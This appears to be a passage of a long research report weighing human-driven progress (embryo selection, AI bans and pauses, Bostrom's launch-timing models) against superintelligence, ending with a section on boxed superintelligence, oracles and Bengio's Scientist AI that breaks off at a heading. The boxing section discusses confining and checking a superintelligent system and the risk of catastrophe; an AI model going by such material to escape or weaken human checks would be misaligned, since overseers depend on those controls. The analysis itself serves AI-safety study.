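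Progress by emulations would be human-driven in one sense, because they would have human memories and motives and might consider themselves the people whose brains they came from. In economic terms, however, an emulated scientist is software that does research without human direction, and its owner can copy it and speed it up. Hanson's economy is therefore not evidence of what people can do without advanced AI. Research on emulation might also produce other kinds of AI before it produces emulations. Bostrom has warned that partial knowledge of how brains work could help developers build AI that imitates some of the brain's methods.

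### Are a few exceptional minds enough?

Among methods that keep researchers biological, embryo selection is the closest to having an effect, but that effect falls far short of the 250-fold increase in research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade. In a long-running American study of children in the top 1% for mathematical ability, those in the top quarter of the group were later about three times as likely to hold a patent as those in the bottom quarter. If ability follows a bell curve, the two quarters differ by the equivalent of about 11 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 7.3 points would roughly double a person's output of inventions. This estimate is generous, because the groups probably differed in other ways too.

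Doubling every researcher's output through embryo selection would take most of a century and still leave a shortfall of more than a hundredfold. If all parents began selecting embryos in 2027, the first of their children would enter research in about 2052, and the last researchers born without selection would retire around 2090. Embryo selection also requires IVF, which accounts for fewer than one in a hundred births worldwide.

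Advocates reply that the average matters less than the number of exceptional people, because a few such people make the most important discoveries. A modest rise in the average does increase that number sharply. If every child gained 7.3 IQ points, about seven times as many people would have an IQ above 160, a level that one person in 30,000 now reaches. A gain of 24 points would increase their number 250-fold. If only a tenth of children benefited, they would need to gain 39 points to produce the same 250-fold increase. Five rounds of iterated selection might come close to a 39-point gain, but only if every round worked as well as the first, which is an optimistic assumption.

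So the reply is right that moderate gains can greatly increase the number of extremely able people. But 250 times as many people with IQs above 160 would mean 250 times as much research only if such people were already doing all of it. Different people often make the same discovery independently, as happened with calculus and natural selection, which suggests that without a particular genius the world would often have waited only a few more years. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that when a star biologist died, close collaborators published 5–8% less afterwards. They later found that newcomers then entered the field and produced unusually influential papers, so a star can hold some researchers back while helping others.

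Exceptional minds would also help some fields more than others. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about very little evidence. A mathematician or physicist can sometimes do that. A researcher testing a drug against ageing has to wait to see how long people live, although a better researcher might choose a better drug.

A comment on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests that smarter people could find better ways to make people smarter, and so on. This would be a slow, human version of the intelligence explosion, with each round taking about 25 years unless someone found a way to enhance adults. Most of the 40 years that Bostrom's average person has left would pass before enhanced researchers could improve medicine. Strong genetic enhancement could still be transformative in the second half of this century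 for someone who cares about what humanity can eventually do and has no deadline.

Another participant in that discussion mentions easier gains, such as ending lead poisoning. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that lead lowers the average child's IQ by about 6 points in poorer countries. If this uncertain estimate is roughly right, removing lead would raise a typical child's IQ there about as much as choosing the best of ten embryos, at far lower cost and without advances in biology.

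### Safety, inequality and consent

Doctors do not consider polygenic embryo screening ready for use. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, says it is not part of standard care and that professional societies have warned against offering it. One fear is that selecting for intelligence would also select for some illness. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports Herasight's claim that such trade-offs are rare and that a low risk of one disease often goes with a low risk of others. The company has an obvious interest in that result. A better reply is that the parents could have had any of these embryos without screening, so selection adds little danger to the child beyond that of IVF.

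That reply does not work for editing or for many rounds of selection, which would produce combinations of genes that no living person has. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses Algernon's law, a general reason for caution. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. But some past drawbacks no longer matter much. For example, needing more food to fuel the brain is a serious handicap in a famine but a trivial one in a rich country. Breeders have also changed animals far faster than natural selection did, though this often harmed the animals' health.

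Herasight charges as much as $50,000 for the service, which raises concerns about inequality. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) fear a society of genetic haves and have-nots. They quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of another screening company, who expects parents to be interested in a tool that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. MIT has a limited number of places, so a child who got in this way would take a place from someone else. Everyone can use a discovery, however, so the case for public funding is stronger if enhancement improves research. Funding would not remove all of the inequality, because Herasight's score is less accurate for people without European ancestry. Its correlation with intelligence among African Americans was only 64% as strong, so on the earlier arithmetic their gain from ten embryos would be under 5 points instead of 7.3.

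An embryo cannot consent to selection, but nobody consents to their genes or upbringing, and most people think parents may try to give a child advantages. Still, parents who have paid for intelligence may treat the child differently. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns of false expectations, of children treated as objects, and of stigma attached to traits that parents avoid. He recommends that governments consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases.

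The problem is worse if society creates people for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. Such children might prefer to become musicians, so the programme would have to either create many more children than it had jobs for or violate their freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that an enhanced group might seize power, and they propose to enhance people slowly, choose visibly altruistic ones and place them in well-designed institutions. Choosing altruistic people is feasible with adults but not with embryos, because no one can observe an embryo's character.

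Critics go further and call the project eugenics, as Truthdig does in the title of *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In an abstract reprinted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls breeding several human generations in a laboratory "in vitro eugenics". Defenders answer that the worst crimes of the eugenics movement, such as forced sterilisation, came from state coercion, whereas parents today would choose for themselves. That difference is important, but it becomes less clear if enhancement is meant to speed up research, because a few willing families could not change a workforce of ten million. Governments would have to persuade much of the population, and in the surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection*, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that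 IVF was about as unpopular before the first birth in 1978 and gained support quickly after people saw a healthy baby.

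## What would banning or delaying superintelligence cost in progress?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development while people enhance human intelligence, which could take decades. How much progress would be lost depends on how long the halt lasts and which AI systems people may use during it. Some proposals would leave nearly all research to people, while the most detailed plan for a delay would have AI do most of it.

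### What each proposal leaves running

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would nearly freeze AI development. It would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would also ban some research on AI methods, because a more efficient method could produce a dangerous system below that limit. People could keep using current applications, and companies could keep finding new uses for them.

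Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations, about a thousand times higher than the draft agreement would. Developers could keep improving tools such as protein predictors, as long as they stopped short of AGI. His proposal should therefore slow progress less than the draft agreement. How much less depends on how much tools can speed up the people who use them.

*AI 2040* proposes a very different kind of delay. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its recommendation, Plan A, is written as a story about the years to 2040. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold it back for ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down", which is misleading about the economy.

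Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the delay would work. Inspectors from both countries find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can monitor. The two governments then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems match the best human experts, and use millions or even billions of copies to work on AI safety and most other problems.

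Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth under the plan as "roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that output doubles. In the scenario's economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, which doubles output every 16 months. It grows this fast even though the two governments let the production of robots and AI chips grow no more than fourfold a year.

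Plan A describes a world with human-level AI but no superintelligence, so it doesn't show what people can do without advanced AI. Its growth figures may also be far too high. One sympathetic reviewer guessed 30–60% a year, and some of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues doubted that a developed economy could sustain even 10%, since none ever has. But if AI turns out to be that much weaker, delaying superintelligence would probably mean giving up less progress.

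The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, an alternative that comes much closer to human-driven progress. All major countries ban AI research for an unspecified time, and computer scientists come to regard such research as biologists regard human cloning. AI progress becomes at least ten times slower. If superintelligence had been four years away, it would now be at least 40 years away, and 40 years is how long the average person in Bostrom's analysis has left to live.

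The project prefers Plan A partly because it doubts that a long ban would hold. Arms control agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might secretly build superintelligence in somewhat over a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a university department's computers might eventually be enough for a dangerous system. The reviewer doubted that a taboo could slow research tenfold without intrusive surveillance. If these worries are right, a long ban could delay AI-driven progress by decades and still end in an uncontrolled race. A ban that did hold might become permanent, and much more progress would then be lost.

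### Autonomous agents against tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, estimates the economic cost of limiting AI to tools by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never works alone. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can make more of them by buying more computing power.

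The two economies differ in what counts as labour:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. In Agent World, agents also join the research workforce, which raises A. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying the unknown inputs, such as how much computing power an agent needs.

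| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 times |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 times |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World, with a mean gap of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median gap of 2.6. By 2045, its economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with enormous growth pull that average up. Compounding the mean growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of only 2.1, and compounding the medians gives about 1.7. These smaller ratios describe a typical run better, and they would still mean a very large loss from banning agents.

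Tools add only 0.2 percentage points to growth, so in this model almost all the cost of a ban comes from giving up autonomous AI. If governments had already banned autonomous AI, freezing tools as well would reduce output in 2045 by only another 3%. This probably understates what tools can do. Sytsma assumes they raise a human researcher's output by 10–90% but have no direct effect on other workers' output, so his results leave out the direct gain from, for example, a tool that lets one accountant do the work of two.

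Agent World is also deliberately optimistic. Sytsma assumes that developers have made AI safe, that firms can replace people without friction, and that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. Even so, the benefits depend on automating nearly all research. Growth rises only slightly where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but by 2045 it is more than 25 points higher where they make up over 90%. This resembles the earlier results on weak links.

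The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues would expect a smaller loss, since they forecast only modestly faster growth even with rapid AI progress. They also expected the gains to be unequal. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), their forecast for the rapid scenario has the richest tenth holding 80% of all wealth by 2050, and about ten million fewer jobs. Many people might therefore lose much less from a ban than the figures for total output suggest.

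#### How much risk would the extra growth justify?

Sytsma calculated how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth, though he did not model an AI catastrophe. The figure is 2.8 times one year's GDP for a planner with little aversion to risk and 1.2 times for a very cautious one. He considers this threshold low, since preventing human extinction is plausibly worth far more.

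His figures also imply a limit on acceptable risk. The least cautious planner in his calculation values output by its square root, and would be indifferent between the two worlds if Tool World's output were 23% higher. Suppose that Agent World has a chance p of destroying the whole economy at the start. The planner is then indifferent when

1.23 × (1 − p)² = 1

which gives a p of about 10%. The more cautious planners in his calculation would accept no chance of total ruin at all, because their formula treats having nothing as infinitely bad. This is an artefact of the formula as much as a moral judgement, but it shows that extra income by itself is a weak argument for taking extreme risks.

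Short delays cost much less than a ban. In the median run, if agents can start copying themselves one year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or 5% for each month. The estimate for the full year is very uncertain, ranging from 20% to 380%.

That figure is more relevant to people who want to slow AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If such measures delayed autonomous AI by six months, Sytsma's median estimate would put the loss at about 30% of one year's output. That is a large loss for a safety measure, but many times smaller than the loss from a ban that lasted until 2045.

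### Bostrom's case for haste

Bostrom reaches a much higher limit on acceptable risk because he counts years of life instead of income. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 more years without it and about 1,400 with it. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

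so x can be as high as 97%. The general rule is that x must be below 1 − (years without superintelligence / years with it), with each number of years weighted by how good life would be. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%. The 97% therefore depends on a near-total victory over ageing, and on that victory reaching nearly everyone.

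#### Waiting for safer AI

A choice between now and never leaves out the most plausible reason for a pause, which is that safety research might reduce the risk. Bostrom therefore also models the best time to launch. In this version, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch (1/40) and m₁ of 0.07% after it (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. The best delay is

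t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, people alive today gain most from an immediate launch. In the formula, each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Waiting is better as long as the gain in safety is larger than the loss from those deaths.

The table applies the formula to several levels of risk. Safety progress of 5% means each year's risk is 5% lower than the previous year's, so a 50% risk falls to 47.5% after one year.

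| Risk at the start | Progress 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Long delays are unnecessary when the risk falls very quickly and often pointless when it falls very slowly. Most of the delays are short compared with a lifetime, but launching after them is still extremely dangerous. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the formula gives a delay of nine years, after which the risk of killing everyone is still 32%.

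Other assumptions change the delay in that example but don't turn it into a long ban. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from 9 to 15 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to 6 years. Bostrom also finds that aversion to risk makes longer waits worthwhile but does not overturn the general result.

One of his simplifications makes waiting look deadlier than it is. He puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. His model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times as many. That rate gives people an average of 40 more years to live, which is reasonable, but most people die late in life, and a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years.

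If the death rate before the launch stayed at 0.76%, the best delay in the same example would be about 28 years instead of 9, or about 10 years instead of none if the starting risk were 20%. The 28-year and 10-year figures are too high, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. On Bostrom's own terms, the best delay in each case lies somewhere between the two figures, so his argument against long delays is weaker than his simple model implies.

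#### When to pause

In Bostrom's later models, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before anyone has built human-level AI, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

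Bostrom and the AI Futures Project disagree less about when to pause than their reputations suggest. Plan A also puts its main pause at a stage when very capable systems already exist and can help with safety research. The pause lasts about five years in the scenario, which is longer than Bostrom usually recommends but well within the range of his simple model for someone who thinks the risk is high. Both differ sharply from Plan S and the draft agreement, which would stop AI before researchers had such systems to study.

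Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might move research to secret military projects, or to the countries least willing to cooperate. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterward. Early restrictions that seemed pointless might make people less willing to accept later ones. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so they cannot show that pausing is wrong. But they do mean that the delays in his tables are best cases, in which somebody can choose the date and keep to it.

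### What if people could extend life without superintelligence?

Bostrom's figure of 40 years leaves out any large medical advance that people might make without superintelligence. The next table shows how the answers change if such advances let people live longer. It uses his formulas, with safety progress of 5% a year.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
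|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | none | 9 years |
| 48 | 97% | none | 11 years |
| 60 | 96% | none | 15 years |
| 100 | 93% | 5 years | 23 years |
| 200 | 86% | 19 years | 37 years |

Human-driven medicine hardly affects the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, because even 200 years is short compared with 1,400. It matters much more for deciding when to build it, because people who expect to live another century can wait for safer AI and few of them will die in the meantime.

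Halving the risk of death at every age, as in the second row, would lengthen the best delay by less than three years. Only a treatment that slowed ageing itself could justify waiting for decades on this basis.

People might prefer to delay superintelligence even before a treatment for aging exists. In Bostrom's example, they become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years. They would face today's mortality risk for 5 years and a tenth of it for the other 45, which adds up to less than 10 years at today's risk.

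When he assumed that the death rate fell immediately to its post-superintelligence level, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically. For this test, he used his model in which most safety gains come early, and he discounted later years of life by 3% a year. With a 1.5% discount rate, the pauses became much longer where the initial risk was high. His conclusion that better medicine matters only moderately therefore depends partly on how heavily people discount later years of life.

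One critic objected that Bostrom considers many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough in the next 20 to 40 years. The criticism is fair, because people who would give up superintelligence mainly argue that there are other ways to a long life. But the evidence on ageing gives that argument little support so far. People could plausibly add several years to the average life by the 2060s, but trials are so slow that adding a century would be very surprising. The first three rows of the table are the realistic ones for most people now alive.

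The same rows show why people's interests conflict. A healthy young person who expects to live 60 more years does best with a 15-year delay if the risk starts at 50%. Someone with ten years left does best with an immediate launch, and would accept a risk of up to about 65% rather than wait for it to fall. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from haste. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

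### Who gets to take the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI, objects that few people would accept Bostrom's bargain. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. People want more than long and pleasant lives, such as a future for their children and for humanity. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

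This is a strong objection to using the 97% figure as a guide to policy. Bostrom could reply that people have not thought carefully about what they would gain, and that those who say in a survey that they would refuse treatment for ageing might want it at 80. But that would be a reason to inform people before asking them, not to decide for them.

#### Eight billion deaths for 1,400 years

Another critic imagines a government that could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97% today. Average remaining life would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. This is therefore an improvement under Bostrom's simple model, although it means killing about eight billion people. Bostrom himself notes that the risk in the model can stand for the expected share of people who die.

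The critic then argues that the gamble is even worse than the massacre, because the massacre would leave 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. On this view, anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer the massacre to a gamble with the same odds, and since the massacre is monstrous, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom replied that his model is meant only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. His first reply is correct, and in it he concedes the main point, that life expectancy alone cannot settle the question. His second is less convincing, because a company that launched a system it thought might kill everyone would be doing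 more than letting technology advance. Most people think it wrong to impose a large risk of death on others without their agreement.

The objection is somewhat weaker at lower risks. Most people accept a small risk of death from surgery that could save their lives, and societies accept small risks to everyone from useful technologies. The objection does not show whether a 1% risk is acceptable or how valuable a shorter delay would be.

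#### Counting future generations

Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom counts only people alive now, since Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that the welfare of future generations matters enormously. Bostrom has answered that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

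Even modest concern for later generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran the timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best delay would rise from 9 to about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. People alive today would still expect to live almost 700 more years on average.

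Suppose instead that only humanity's survival counts, and that without superintelligence the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%, which takes 64 years in the same example. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right on such a view if they make extinction less likely.

Most adults alive today would die before a delay of that length ended. In the earlier worked example, human-driven progress would raise the level of technology 2.2-fold in 64 years if the number of researchers kept growing 4% a year, and 1.6-fold if it stayed constant.

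The calculation also assumes that safety research keeps cutting the risk by 5% a year for six decades. If a ban left researchers with only weak systems to study, they might run out of useful work long before then. Any delay after that would mean more deaths and less progress without making the eventual launch much safer. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would prevent this, while the AI Futures Project would rely on closely supervised AI systems.

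## How much progress could a boxed superintelligence deliver?

A boxed superintelligence could only answer questions or submit designs. People would check what it produced, decide what to use, and do the experiments and construction themselves. If this arrangement worked, nobody would have to choose between banning superintelligence for a long time and launching it early. Experts disagree about whether people could reliably confine a system much smarter than they are. The estimates below assume they could.

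### Oracles, enslaved gods and Scientist AI

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word oracle for a system that only answers questions, and genie for one that carries out a command and then waits for the next. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he suggests that anyone who plans to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. He also thinks either system could more or less do the other's work, since an oracle could supply the plans for a genie. An oracle's answers may therefore be just as good, but people have to carry them out.

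In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a scenario he calls "Enslaved God", in which people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce what *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) calls "unimaginable technology and wealth". Whether this turns out well depends on the people in control. Conn gives no timetable, and the pace would depend mostly on what happens outside the box.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build an AI that has no goals, rather than confine one that has them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next.

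Research with such a system would run in a cycle. The system proposes competing theories and suggests experiments to tell them apart, people run the experiments, and the results are added to the data. The system favours experiments with a high expected information gain, meaning their results should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one bit of information would be enough to identify the right one. An experiment that would succeed 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other yields 0.53 bits on average. An experiment with success rates of 60% and 40% yields only 0.03 bits. The first is about 18 times as informative, though both might take the same time in the laboratory.

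Nobody has built a full Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. But it gives no algorithm for a crucial early step, sorting the training text into established facts and mere claims.

### When thinking is no longer the slow part

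In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same rule applies to research:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If thinking takes 30% of the time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the project speeds up by 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003), or about 1.4-fold. A ten-year project would still take seven years. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the speed-up is about tenfold. Infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve either figure. (This is the strictest case of the weak-links argument, in which nothing can make up for a slow task.)

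Boxing a superintelligence adds time for checking. The table shows this report's own calculations for thinking that is 1,000 times faster, with the extra checking time given as a share of the project's original length.

| Share of time spent thinking | No extra checking | Checking adds 10% | Checking adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.2 times | no gain |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
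| 90% | 9.9 times | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 9.0 times | 3.2 times |

Strict checking slows progress most in the fields where a boxed superintelligence would otherwise help most. An amount of checking that would barely change a laboratory biologist's speed-up would cut a theorist's from 91-fold to ninefold.

Speeding up research increases progress less than proportionally, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose all of today's research ran faster but nobody started extra projects. In the earlier worked example (β = 2.4 and initial growth of 1.25% a year), a 1.4-fold speed-up would yield about 12 years of ordinary progress in a decade, compared with 9 without it. A tenfold speed-up would yield about 46 years. A century of progress in a decade would require a 64-fold speed-up, which is possible only if thinking makes up more than 98% of research time.

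The right value of p varies from field to field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. He proposes measuring these three factors separately for fields as different as cancer drugs and software.

### Experiments, trials and construction

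Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the rest of research into experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Many of the delays are administrative. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points to the months universities spend negotiating data-sharing agreements, and to slow hiring, visas and peer review. Robots do not remove the physical delays. Meyer notes in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, took 17 days to attempt 58 materials because robots cannot shorten the time a material needs in the furnace. Even in AI research, most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

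Dario Amodei gave a similar list in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals develop at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and customs also restrict what people may do, and some things are physically impossible.

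The need for data would affect Scientist AI directly. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explain that more computing power brings its answers closer to the best conclusion its data allow. If the data are poor, that conclusion may still be wrong. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. Yet they warn that such a system might not be able to cure ageing or build with nanobots.

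Despite his list, Amodei expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimated that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that far more talent could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it, a delay caused by a missing idea. However, many other bacterial curiosities led nowhere and are easy to overlook in hindsight, so CRISPR may make biology look more limited by ideas than it is.

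The AI Amodei describes can use the internet, order materials, control laboratory equipment and work for weeks on its own, so it is not boxed. He says it could also tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students, and a boxed system could do the same. But a boxed system would have to wait for people to do the work and report back, so his forecast is better read as an upper limit on what such a system could deliver.

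#### Can intelligence shorten the wait?

A superintelligence might need fewer experiments, whereas Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed. If better choices made half of the experiments unnecessary, the speed-up in the 30% case would rise from 1.4-fold to about 2.9-fold, more than faster thinking alone could achieve. A participant in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of AI forecasts, accepts that excellent choices can partly compensate but says the slowest step can still hold up the whole process.

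Better products are also quicker to test. Amodei blames much of the slowness of drug trials on drugs that barely work. For example, the ageing trial described earlier would need to run for five years and record about 840 deaths to detect a drug that cut death rates by a fifth. For a drug that halved death rates, it would need only about 88 deaths, which would occur among the same 7,500 volunteers in under eight months.

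Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It argues that brilliant minds running at 10,000 times human speed would notice they were waiting for experiments and work on reducing the wait. It cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent. After years of improving their methods, the project's scientists raised their coverage of the genome from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly 15 months.

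That is good evidence that a bottleneck can be overcome suddenly. But the scientists could build and test new machines, whereas a boxed system could only submit designs. Construction would be limited in the same way. Epoch AI cites a study by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its capacity in weeks. If people do the building, or have to approve each new kind of robot, capacity will grow much more slowly.

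### Which answers can people check?

Formal proofs are the output best suited to a boxed superintelligence, because a small program can check them regardless of who or what wrote them. Each proof is written in a language such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from the ones before. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, the company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

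Materials are harder to check than proofs. A-Lab's developers reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of them was new. Both sides were working from measurements of real samples but disagreed about how to interpret them.

The most important evidence about a drug may not exist yet. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. If half of the 7,500 volunteers in the earlier trial took the drug, there would be a 31% chance of seeing even one case. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 people on the drug. Larger trials do not help with harms that take years to appear. Doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about 30 years before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer that typically struck the women's daughters in their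 teens or twenties. A superintelligence might have predicted the danger, but people would have had to trust the prediction or wait years to confirm it.

Human reviewers could check a large volume of answers. If the world's ten million researchers each took a month to check each result, they could check 120 million a year, about 40 times the number of scientific papers now published each year. Review would be a greater problem for long chains of discoveries, where each step depends on the last. If each step needed a month of review before anyone could ask the next question, a line of research could advance only 12 steps a year.

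The AI's answers may become very cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs for a given task fall fourfold a year, AI work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years. The price of a drug trial is not falling nearly as fast, so most of the budget for boxed research would go to checking which answers are right.

### Would the progress still be human-driven?

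Progress from a boxed superintelligence would be human-driven in the sense that people would choose the questions, carry out the experiments and decide what to build. In economic terms it would not be human-driven, because software would supply the ideas, as with brain emulations.

People would also understand less of what they were using. This has already happened in mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Nobody could check the whole proof by hand, but mathematicians had chosen the question, understood the answer and gradually accepted the proof.

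Bengio hopes that Scientist AI would do better by explaining its conclusions in as much detail as a user requests. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that its quick and often more accurate answers would generally remain hard to interpret, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgement. Explanations also take time to absorb. A doctoral student needs about five years to reach the frontier of a field. If the field made ten years' progress every year, the frontier would move on by 50 years' progress in that time.

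People who cannot follow the system's answers will also struggle to choose good questions. They could ask it what to investigate next, as the Scientist AI research cycle already allows, but they would then only approve or refuse its proposals. That veto would still give them real power, particularly over what people build, but much less than directing the research would.

### Would competition keep the box closed?

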